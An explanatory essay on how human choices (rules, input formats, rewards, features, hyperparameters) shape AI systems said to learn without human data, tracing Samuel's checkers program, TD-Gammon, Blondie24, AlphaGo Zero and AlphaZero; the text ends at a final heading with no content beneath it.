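# Human knowledge in the rules, representations and rewards of AI systems trained without human data

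## What "without human data" means and where human choices enter

Most AI systems in wide use learn from records of human activity, mainly text that people wrote. A smaller group uses data-free training, which involves no recorded human behaviour or text. These systems learn only from the results of their own attempts in an environment that people built. They may play a game against copies of themselves, practise in a simulated world or search for proofs in a formal logic. The idea goes back to the checkers programs of the 1950s.

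People write the rules of the environment, decide what counts as success, design the learning program and choose which version to publish, even for systems that developers often describe as starting *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate", or as learning "without human knowledge". Developers can partly measure how much of the resulting skill comes from these choices by removing one, training again and seeing how much performance drops.

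Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, makes the boldest current version of the claim. Its founder, David Silver, led the research at Google DeepMind behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In a company description published with a joint announcement (Google Cloud, 2026), Ineffable says it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills "without relying on human data". It expects the system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them. Investors put in $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Two months later the company still had no product, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The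 evidence for and against the claim must therefore come from older systems, several of which Silver helped to build.

Silver's case starts from the limits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, explains that these models are trained in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across vast amounts of human text. During post-training, human evaluators often rate its answers, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. An evaluator who mistakes a good but unfamiliar idea for an error will therefore train the model away from it. Kahn gives the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which expert commentators thought was an error but which turned out to be a key to AlphaGo's win.

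AlphaGo, the system that found the move, had studied games between people, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). The example is therefore a good argument against letting human judges score every step, but a weaker one against starting from human records. Silver also has a reason for avoiding human data that does not depend on performance. Physics World reported that he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI the knowledge humans already have leaves open the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

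Researchers also use the phrase "zero data" for language models that are pretrained on human text and then trained further on problems they generate themselves. These models are not data-free in the sense used here, because human text shaped them during pretraining.

### How a system learns from its own attempts

The usual method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. The learner receives an observation, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability. The environment, which is the game, simulator or formal system that responds to the action, then returns a new observation and a reward. The reward is a number that a rule called the reward function computes from what happened. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that tend to lead to high reward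 more probable, and the process repeats, often many millions of times.

The learner usually tries to increase a weighted total of future rewards and not only the next one:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps further away keeps about 37% of its weight. With γ at 0.9, it keeps less than 0.003%, so a small reward now outweighs almost any reward that far away. The designers choose γ, which is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting of the training or search procedure that is set from outside rather than learned during the run.

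In modern systems the policy is normally a neural network, a large formula made of layers of simple arithmetic units, with adjustable numbers called weights on the connections between them. The network takes a description of the board as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each move. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have produced a better output. Another hyperparameter, the learning rate, sets the size of each adjustment.

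In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, learned this way over millions of practice games, according to MIT Technology Review. Training makes the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. Because the opponent improves at the same pace, the program keeps facing a player of roughly its own strength, which no fixed opponent could offer. Self-play removes the need for human opponents and records of human games, but people still have to write the rules and define what counts as a win.

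### Why no learner starts from nothing

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, supplied a useful way to sort what a system starts with. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the abilities of any agent, animal or machine, as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letter *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in formats of representation, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. For a Go program, *a* would include the rule that adjusts the weights and any tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Representing the board as a 19 by 19 grid belongs to *r*. A hand-written hint that corners are easier to secure than the centre would belong to *k* because it is domain knowledge, a fact about one task that designers build into a system. The games the program plays are *e*. A true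 blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to zero, perhaps only an operation that changes weights in response to reward. Marcus wrote the paper to dispute DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, as a blank slate.

According to Marcus, the "no free lunch" theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996 implies that *a* cannot be exactly zero. For example, three on-off switches can form eight patterns. Suppose a learner has to label each pattern yes or no and has already received the right labels for five of them. The other three could have any of 2³ = 8 combinations of labels. If all eight combinations are equally likely, every method of guessing gets an average of one and a half of the three right, the same as flipping a coin. The five known labels don't help unless the learner assumes some connection between known and unknown cases, for instance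 that similar patterns tend to have the same label.

An assumption of this sort is an inductive bias, a tendency that a network or algorithm has, before any data arrive, to learn some patterns more easily than others. Different learning methods have different biases. According to Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher whom Marcus quotes, neural networks assume continuity, while methods that compare new cases with stored ones assume that similar things behave alike.

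Wolpert's theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those with no regularity, and nobody trains a system for those. In a world with some order, a mild and very general bias may help a learner a great deal. The theorem therefore rules out a learner with no biases, but it does not show that anyone must give a Go program knowledge of Go. It also matters less, in principle, to a program that knows the rules of a finite game, because the program could work out every line of play to the end and would have no unseen cases. In practice, Go has far more positions than any computer could visit, so a Go program has to generalise from a tiny sample, and its biases still matter.

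For *r*, Marcus relies on a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat about the trade-off between bias and variance. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a different sample of data. Its average squared error then splits into parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias, in this statistical sense, is the distance between the learner's average answer and the truth. Variance is how much its answers differ from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the data that no learner could predict. A learner with few restrictions can fit almost anything, so it has low bias but high variance. Restrictions reduce the variance but add a systematic error wherever they don't suit the problem. Choosing restrictions that suit the problem avoids this trade-off, and much of that choice lies in how the system represents its inputs.

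Convolution, a common design for networks that process images, is the standard example. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector at every position on a grid, so a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another. A network given a Go board as an unstructured list of 361 numbers would have to learn the shape separately in each place. Marcus concludes that *r* can never be zero either, and that the choice of representation arguably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

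Both results set a minimum for what must be built in, but neither shows how much more a good system needs. Training without human data is a special case because variance falls as data accumulate, and a program that makes its own data can have as much as its computers can produce. Researchers disagree about how much more is needed. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Silver's former doctoral supervisor, argued in a 2019 essay that the largest advances in AI have come from heavy computation with little built-in knowledge, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Sutton calls this the "bitter lesson" because researchers keep putting their own intuitions into programs and keep losing to systems without them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, took a similar position in a 2017 debate with Marcus. Marcus had listed ten candidates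 for built-in machinery, including objects, causality and a sense of place, and LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's best-known work is on convolution, which LeCun justified in 1989 by the need to build prior knowledge into a network.

Marcus also has a position to defend, since he believes that infants are born with a good deal of mental structure and that AI needs more of it. But he acknowledges that he knew of no systematic search for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many different problems. He describes a method that could provide part of the answer, which is to take a working system, remove its built-in pieces one at a time and see whether it still performs. DeepMind's sequence of Go programs roughly followed that method. Marcus seems right to warn that a short list of ingredients that suffices for two-player board games, where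 every piece is visible and chance plays no part, may not suffice for very different problems.

### The routes by which human input enters

Marcus's scheme sorts ingredients but does not measure them, and it leaves some out. Reward has no letter of its own. Experience appears as the opposite of built-in structure, although in data-free training people also built the world in which the experience takes place. A list of the points at which somebody has to make a decision is more practical for examining actual systems:

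- Somebody writes the rules of the environment, whether these are the rules of chess, the physics of a simulated robot or the axioms of a logic.
- Developers fix the format of inputs and actions: DeepMind's player of Atari video games, for example, received the pixels of the screen and the score, and could push a joystick in eight directions or press a fire button.
- The person training the model sets the reward, as Kahn notes in describing Ineffable's method, and may add reward shaping, which means intermediate rewards that guide learning towards a final goal.
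- Through the curriculum, the order and selection of training tasks, designers decide what the learner meets early, late or never.
- Engineers design the network, including the number of layers and the connections between them, and each design has its own inductive biases.
- In tuning, the same engineers try many hyperparameter settings and keep those that work, so that lessons from failed runs pass into the successful one.
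- For the evaluation, people choose the tests, the opponents and the version of the system whose results they publish.

Some of these decisions weaken a claim of independence more than others. Some define the problem. A program cannot learn chess without some source for the rules, but the rules contain no advice on how to play well. Other decisions help solve the problem. A bonus for capturing pieces gives the learner knowledge that strong players have and that it would otherwise have had to discover. Several decisions fall between the two, and classifying them requires examining the particular system. An input format, for example, may only report the state of the game, or it may pick out the features that experts consider important.

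### Two meanings of "no human knowledge"

The phrase "no human knowledge" can mean that a system did not get its ability from human know-how about the task, or that it contains no knowledge of how people think, what they want or how they will react. Any part of a system that represents these things about people is a human model, and some safety researchers see reasons to build systems without human models.

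Either claim can be true while the other is false. An older chess program owes much of its skill to openings and rules of thumb that grandmasters supplied, but it has no representation of what anybody wants. A driving program might learn by trial and error in a simulator, with no human advice about driving, and still acquire a fair model of pedestrians if the programmers had scripted the simulated ones to behave like real ones. Ineffable's stated ambition mixes the two claims. A superlearner might well invent its own language without human help, but to rediscover English it would need information about the people who speak it.

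Specific systems are good evidence of where a skill came from because their developers recorded what they supplied and, in many cases, measured what happened without it. Whether a system knows anything about people depends on what information about them could have reached it, which should be judged after the cases have shown what went into each system.

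## Early self-taught programs for checkers and backgammon

Programs for checkers and backgammon were among the first to improve mainly by playing themselves, and their developers described in some detail what they had supplied by hand. Over the years, developers made stronger claims of independence from human knowledge. Arthur Samuel listed the checkers concepts he had given his program in the 1950s, whereas Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel said in 2001 that theirs had learned without human expertise.

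### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel, a researcher at IBM, finished his first learning program in 1955 and showed it on television the next year. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that after eight or ten hours of machine play, the program could play better than the person who wrote it. The program started with the rules, "a sense of direction" that made it press on towards a win, and a list of features that might matter. It had to learn how much each feature mattered and whether it was good or bad.

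The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for it. The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a feature's value for one side minus its value for the other, and each w is a learned weight. Samuel wrote 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and replaced the least useful with unused ones.

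Samuel published the main weights that the program had reached after 42 games, which makes it possible to work through part of an evaluation. A king on one of eight central squares had a weight of +65,536. "Advancement", the number of ordinary pieces on a side's fifth and sixth rows minus the number on its third and fourth, had a weight of −256. Holding two particular squares on the back row while the opponent had no kings had a weight of −64. Suppose Black has just moved and has one king in the centre, an advancement count two higher than White's, and both back-row squares. White has no kings and gets no back-row credit. These three features then contribute

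(65,536 × 1) − (256 × 2) − (64 × 1) = 64,960

to Black's score. The central king swamps everything else. The negative weight on advancement came from the program's own games, since Samuel had not told it whether pushing pieces forward was good or bad.

The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it got a move later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, and features that had counted in the position's favour gained weight. In self-play, a version called Alpha adjusted its weights during the game while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. Beta took over Alpha's weights when Alpha won a game or, in later tests, most of its games.

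Samuel pointed out a weakness in this procedure. It rewards scores that agree with later scores, and a useless score can do that perfectly. For example, a program that scored positions by counting the squares on the board would never have to correct itself. Samuel prevented this by setting the piece-advantage term himself and not letting the program change it. He called the term "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task", and noted that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better give-away checkers. The term therefore did much of what a reward function does in later systems. It also contained advice on how to play, because Samuel valued kings and ordinary pieces in a ratio of three to two and calculated the advantage in a way that encouraged the program to trade pieces when it was ahead.

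Samuel also had some evidence of how much the features mattered, because he had tried several abstract ways of scoring a position without the usual checkers concepts and none had worked. With the features, the program became a "better-than-average" player, although after 28 games it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel chose not to supply standard openings, but he did use his own judgment between experiments, when he corrected faults in the learning procedure and started the second series of games with features that had done well in the first.

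The list of features was still the main obstacle eight years later, when Samuel wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that learning had soon reached a plateau because the list was inadequate. He had consulted some of the world's best players, but they could not explain what they knew in terms he could program, and he had made no progress in getting the machine to invent features. The 1967 program also used an improved method of learning from book games, which are records of expert play, so it no longer learned without human data. It lost all four games it played by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, in 1965. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work nevertheless gave many people the impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

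### TD-Gammon and temporal-difference learning

Samuel's idea of correcting an earlier estimate with a later one became a general method called temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied it to backgammon with a neural network in place of Samuel's weighted sum. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the network's weights after each move, which can be written out as

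wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (∇Yₜ + λ∇Yₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Yₜ₋₂ + …)

Here w stands for the network's weights, α is the learning rate and Yₜ is the network's estimate, at move t, of how the game will end. The gradient ∇Yₜ shows how the estimate would change if each weight rose slightly. The first bracket is the error, the amount by which the estimate changed from one move to the next. The second bracket spreads the correction over the current position and earlier ones, and λ (lambda), a hyperparameter between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for older positions.

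If the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the error is 0.10. The rule then changes the weights to raise the network's estimate for the position just left and, more weakly, for the positions before it. With λ at 0.7, the position three moves further back gets about a third (0.7³ = 0.343) of the full correction. After the last move, the actual result replaces Yₜ₊₁. This links every estimate, through the later ones, to who won, so the program does not need a fixed term like Samuel's to keep its estimates in line with winning.

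Tesauro's first experiments gave the network only the number of pieces on each part of the board. He called them "completely knowledge-free", meaning that nobody had built in any knowledge of how to play backgammon well. The network chose the moves for both sides from the start, and its early games, played at random, could last thousands of moves. Even so, within a few thousand games it learned basic tactics such as hitting exposed enemy pieces. The best network with only this input had 40 hidden units (the units between input and output) and trained on 200,000 games. It played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had hand-made features and had learned from recorded expert games.

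Tesauro then added Neurogammon's features to the raw board. According to Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, the features included the chance that an opponent would hit an exposed piece, the chance of escaping from behind an enemy barrier, and the presence of a "prime", a wall of blocked points. Networks with these inputs became the numbered versions of TD-Gammon:

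| Version | What it had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw-board network | Piece counts only, 200,000 games | About equal to Neurogammon |
| 1.0 (1991) | Expert features added, about 300,000 games | Lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players |
| 2.0 (1992) | A two-move search added, about 800,000 games | Lost 7 points over 38 games against top players |
| 2.1 | Latest version in 1995, about 1,500,000 games | Lost 1 point over 40 games against former world champion Bill Robertie |

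Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but Robertie also judged that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players, based on the quality of its moves.

Self-play with piece counts alone had matched a program that used both expert games and expert features, so the expert games were unnecessary. Adding the expert features made the networks much stronger than Neurogammon and every other program of the time. It is harder to tell how much the features contributed to the final strength, because version 2.0 also had more training and a search. After training, Tesauro added human knowledge about when to double the stakes, which backgammon players can offer to do. TD-Gammon made these decisions by putting its own estimates into a formula that theorists had worked out in the 1970s.

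The program still improved on the judgment of the experts who had suggested its features. For about 30 years, experts had almost always played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of quickly building a strong position. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost pieces more highly. A few leading players tried the move after Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments.

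### How much did backgammon itself contribute?

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, computer scientists at Brandeis University, suspected that the learning method was getting too much credit for Tesauro's results. To test this, they replaced temporal-difference learning with hill-climbing, one of the simplest learning methods, and kept the rest of the set-up close to Tesauro's early experiments. Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. In each round, they added random noise to a copy of the current champion and had the two play a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. They used no gradients and did not try to work out which moves had won the game.

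After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Pollack and Blair's best player won about 45%, which they believed was roughly the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks. They concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped but "was not essential" to TD-Gammon's success.

Pollack and Blair gave most of the credit to self-play, with its evenly matched opponents, and to the game itself. A version of their program that played against itself learned better than versions that played against a fixed opponent, whether weak or strong. A program that plays itself at chess may settle into a narrow style and never learn how to respond to others. In backgammon, the dice keep producing new positions, draws are impossible, even random players eventually finish, and the lead can change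 hands until late in the game. Pollack and Blair estimated the winning chances in positions from their champion's games and found that they typically stayed between about 15% and 85% as long as the two sides could still hit each other's pieces. Nearly every move could therefore affect the result, which gave the program something to learn from.

Their replications also show how much a human adjustment can matter. During the first run, Pollack and Blair had made the test for challengers stricter after 10,000 and 70,000 rounds, which they chose by watching that run. Ten new runs with the same schedule produced only one competitive player. When they instead tied the change to how often challengers were winning, all ten runs succeeded, though none did quite as well as the original. Pollack and Blair attributed the difference to the original's "tailor-made" schedule.

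Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* by testing his 1992 networks directly against Pubeval. The one with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of 10,000 games, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 56% and their 40–45% corresponded to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, where about 400 points separate an average player from a world-class one.

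Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had learned only a linear strategy, in which each feature of the board has a fixed value regardless of the others. Pubeval is linear, so a network that had learned a nonlinear strategy should have beaten it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights stayed so small that the network could hardly have represented a nonlinear strategy.

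The new figures undermine the claim that the two methods reached similar levels, but they do less to weaken the argument that the game itself helped. In 1995 Tesauro had already named the dice as a key ingredient, because they force the program to explore and bring random games to an end. He had also found that a purely linear strategy plays better than a typical human beginner. The choice of backgammon therefore helped, because the game seems to make a decent level of play unusually easy to reach through self-play. Tesauro's learning method seems to account for a large part of the strength beyond that level.

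### Blondie24 and the claim of no human expertise

In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (2001), Chellapilla and Fogel evolved neural networks to play checkers, producing a program that became known as Blondie24. They started with 15 random networks. In each generation, every network produced one randomly altered copy, and all 30 played games against others in the population. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2, and the 15 networks with the most points survived. The process ran for 840 generations, or about 126,000 games, over six months.

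Chellapilla and Fogel replaced Samuel's features with 32 numbers, one for each playable square, which were positive for the network's own pieces and negative for the opponent's. They also let evolution choose the value of a king instead of using the common rule that it is worth one and a half ordinary pieces. However, they restricted the value to between 1 and 3, so a king could never be worth less than an ordinary piece.

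The network's first layer supplied information about which squares are neighbours, which a list of squares would not. It had 91 units, one for each square block of the board from 3 by 3 up to the full 8 by 8, and each unit received only the pieces inside its block. This grouping is a mild inductive bias that would suit many board games.

The other aid, which was specific to checkers, was a direct connection that fed the sum of the 32 inputs to the network's output. This sum measures how far ahead a side is in pieces. Samuel had considered the same quantity the most important thing to measure short of winning, and Chellapilla and Fogel noted that even the best networks in the first, random generation relied on it. Because the calculation was built in, evolution could change how the networks used the sum but did not have to produce it.

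They illustrated how little the program knew by asking readers to imagine playing a game without being told its object, and hearing only a total score after at least five games. This fairly describes the feedback used to select networks, but it leaves out the search. The program looked at least four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and the search code assigned 1 to every won position and −1 to every lost one. The program could therefore find any forced win within its search depth without having learned anything.

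Chellapilla and Fogel tested the best network in 165 online games against people, most of whom did not suspect they were playing a computer. The network's rating was about 2,046, which was higher than that of 99.61% of the site's registered players and put it in the "expert" class, one level below master. Chinook, the strongest checkers program of the time, was rated 2,814. It used features that people had chosen and weighted by hand, records of grandmaster games, and a complete table of endings with up to eight pieces. HPCwire (2000) reported that its developer, Jonathan Schaeffer, acknowledged it was infused with human expertise.

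To test whether the evolved network had learned anything beyond counting pieces, Chellapilla and Fogel matched it against a program that used the same kind of search but scored positions by piece difference alone, counting a king as 1.5 pieces. When both searched eight moves ahead, the network won 10 games, lost 1 and drew 3. Most of these games were unfinished, so a strong checkers program, Blitz98, played them out to decide the result. In a second match, each side had two minutes per move, which let the simpler program search further. The network won 8, lost 2 and drew 4, a margin that could plausibly have come from chance (p = 0.11).

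The first match is good evidence that the network had learned something about position. Chellapilla and Fogel put its advantage at about 400 rating points, but that figure ignores the draws. Counting each draw as half a win, as the website's rating formula does, gives about 265. These figures imply that search and piece-counting alone would reach a rating of roughly 1,650 to 1,800, and that the rest came from evolution. The experiment does not separate what evolution discovered from what the 91 board regions made easy to discover, which would have required evolving another population without the regions.

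### Hand-made parts in other self-play programs

DeepMind's researchers looked back over this work when they introduced AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, listed what people had supplied to earlier programs that reached a high level through self-play:

| Game | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Chess (three studies) | Input features in all three; piece values in two; existing programs as training opponents in two and as a source of game records in one |
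| Checkers | Input features and piece values |
| Backgammon | Input features |
| Othello | Templates from which the program built its features |
| Scrabble | Templates from which the program built its features |
| Poker | Input features and limits on the available actions |

They added that some of this work had also set a network's starting weights through supervised learning, which uses human-labelled or other ready-made examples.

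Go was harder for self-taught programs. NeuroGo used a network designed around Go concepts such as territory and the connections between stones. RLGO used every possible 3 by 3 pattern of stones instead of concepts chosen by experts. Both learned from self-play, but they only played at a weak amateur level. Programs that relied on heavy search had reached a strong amateur level, but they used hand-made features to guide the search.

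The list helps show what was new about AlphaGo Zero, but its backgammon entry fits only the stronger versions of TD-Gammon. Tesauro's raw-board network had no expert features and still played at a strong intermediate level, more than twenty years before AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues also applied the test to their own program and named four kinds of knowledge about Go that it still used.

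## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: what the programs were given

AlphaGo Zero was DeepMind's first Go program to learn without records of human play. It started with random moves, played only against itself, and after three days of training won all 100 games of a match against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the system starts with a neural network that "knows nothing about the game of Go" and called it a significant step towards superhuman algorithms that work "with no human input". In December 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

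### How the training loop works

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output, p, gives a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (a stone on any of the 361 points, or a pass). The value output, v, estimates the game's result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network's weights start at random, so its outputs are useless at first.

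The search improves on the network's guesses by trying out sequences of moves. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Every simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree of positions explored so far, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average of the estimates found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of earlier simulations that tried it. The total is the number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and k is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

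Suppose k is 1 and the total is 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.4 and 60 visits scores 0.10 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.17. A move with Q = 0.05, P = 0.2 and 9 visits scores 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.25. The search therefore tries the second move next, even though its Q is lower. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the estimate to the averages of all the moves that led there. When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π. Moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than moves chosen using p.

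AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go to determine the legal moves in each position, the new position that follows from each move, and the score of any simulation that reaches the end of a game. The program therefore doesn't have to learn what a move does to the board, unlike DeepMind's later program MuZero.

In a training game, the program plays both sides, running a search before each move. It picks the first 30 moves at random in proportion to π, so that the games vary, and then plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. The rules also determine when the game is over and who has won. The result, z, is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others.

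Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a measure of error called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² grows as the predicted result moves away from the real one. The term −π·log p is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term, with c set at 0.0001, penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

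For example, suppose the player to move went on to win and the network had estimated v = 0.2. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Suppose also that the search divided its visits 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% among three moves to which the network had given 20%, 30% and 50%. The second term is 1.34, and it would fall to 0.97 if the network matched the search. Training therefore raises v and shifts probability towards the move that the search preferred. This step uses the rules only indirectly, through procedures that used them to produce both of its targets, z and π.

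The improved network makes the next searches stronger, which gives the network better targets to imitate. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far before it could generate training games.

To test how much human games would have helped, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human players' moves. AlphaGo Zero played better than this network within 24 hours, although after three days it predicted only 49.0% of professionals' moves correctly, against 54.3% for the human-trained network. A stronger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days and 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method and network design but started from human games. It also kept some older hand-made parts, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games. Together, though, the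 two comparisons are strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero did not need human games.

### The domain-knowledge list

Silver and colleagues defined domain knowledge as whatever someone would have to replace for AlphaGo Zero to learn a different game in which two players take turns, and they listed four such items.

The first thing AlphaGo Zero was given is perfect knowledge of the rules, including the legal moves in every position. These rules end any game after 19 × 19 × 2 = 722 moves if the players have not both passed before then. All earlier programs also excluded moves that fill a player's own "eye", an enclosed empty point that helps protect a group of stones from capture. Such moves are usually blunders, but Silver and colleagues left out this piece of playing advice, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid them.

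DeepMind also supplied the Tromp-Taylor scoring rule, which, unlike the scoring rules people use, gives a definite result for any final position. DeepMind used this rule in training and search but scored its test matches by Chinese rules.

The third item is the format of the input, a stack of 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight grids mark the stones of the player to move in the current position and the seven before it, eight mark the opponent's stones in the same positions, and one gives the player's colour. The network needs the history because Go forbids certain repetitions, and the colour because White receives extra points for moving second. Unlike the hand-made features of the earlier AlphaGo, these grids do not pick out anything that experts look for. However, their layout shows which points are neighbours and suits the network's convolutional layers.

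Finally, AlphaGo Zero was given the symmetries of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change how a position plays, so every position has eight equivalent versions. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight, and during the search it gave the network one chosen at random. The roles of Black and White are also interchangeable apart from White's extra points, so the program always presented the board from the point of view of the player to move.

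The list omits an item that fits its own definition, the setting of 0.03 for the noise that AlphaGo Zero adds to its searches. DeepMind changed this setting for chess and shogi.

None of the items gives the program a strategy. The rules, the scoring and the cut-off mostly define the problem, while the grid and the symmetries help to solve it, because the network doesn't have to learn the same pattern separately in each place and orientation.

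### What AlphaZero removed and what it kept

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero as a more generic version of the program. The main differences in what people supplied are these:

| Ingredient | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the search | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation and reflection | In training and search | Removed |
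| Search settings | Tuned automatically for Go | The same for all three games |
| Network that generates games | Best so far, chosen by test matches | Always the latest |
| Input grids | 17 | 17 for Go, 119 for chess, 362 for shogi |
| Noise setting | 0.03 | 0.03 for Go, 0.15 for shogi, 0.3 for chess |
| Very long games | Scored after 722 moves | Same for Go; drawn in chess and shogi |

AlphaZero had to drop the symmetries because chess and shogi lack them. Pawns only move forwards, for instance, and castling differs between the two sides of the board. AlphaZero also dropped tuning for each game, although it took most of its settings from AlphaGo Zero, whose search DeepMind had tuned on Go. The noise was an exception. Its setting depends on the typical number of legal moves, which is much larger in Go than in chess.

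People still had to design input and output formats for each game. In chess, the input grids show each type of piece, the right to castle, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. The network's output for chess has 73 grids of 8 by 8 squares. For a piece on any square, 56 grids represent moves of one to seven squares in each of eight directions, 8 represent knight moves and 9 represent promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. Silver and colleagues also tried replacing the output grids with a plain list of moves for chess and shogi. Training was slightly slower, but the final strength was almost the same.

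In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion program with hand-made features and a tuned library of openings. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost 8. AlphaZero had none of Stockfish's chess expertise, so these results are good evidence that a program can reach that level without it.

AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40 at Go, but this doesn't show that the symmetries were unnecessary, because AlphaZero's training used far more computing power. It generated its games on 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, and trained its networks on 64 newer ones, whereas AlphaGo Zero's networks were trained on graphics processors (GPUs). AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million in three days, and it learned from twice as many positions at each training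 step. It searched half as much before each move, but if the games were about equally long, it did roughly twice as much searching in total.

DeepMind had also changed other parts of the method, such as the test matches between networks, so the result does not isolate the effect of symmetry. The opponent was not the much stronger 40-day version. Chance may also have affected the score, because two equally good players would produce a result at least as lopsided as 60–40 about once in 18 matches. AlphaZero does show that a program can reach this level without built-in symmetry, given enough computing power.

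An earlier experiment suggests how much built-in symmetry helps when data are limited. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reported on networks that learned to predict moves from a fixed collection of human games. The full design predicted 36.8% of moves correctly. Without built-in reflection symmetry, accuracy fell to 35.0%, the largest drop from removing any single feature. Symmetry probably matters less in self-play, where a program can compensate by generating more games.

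### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

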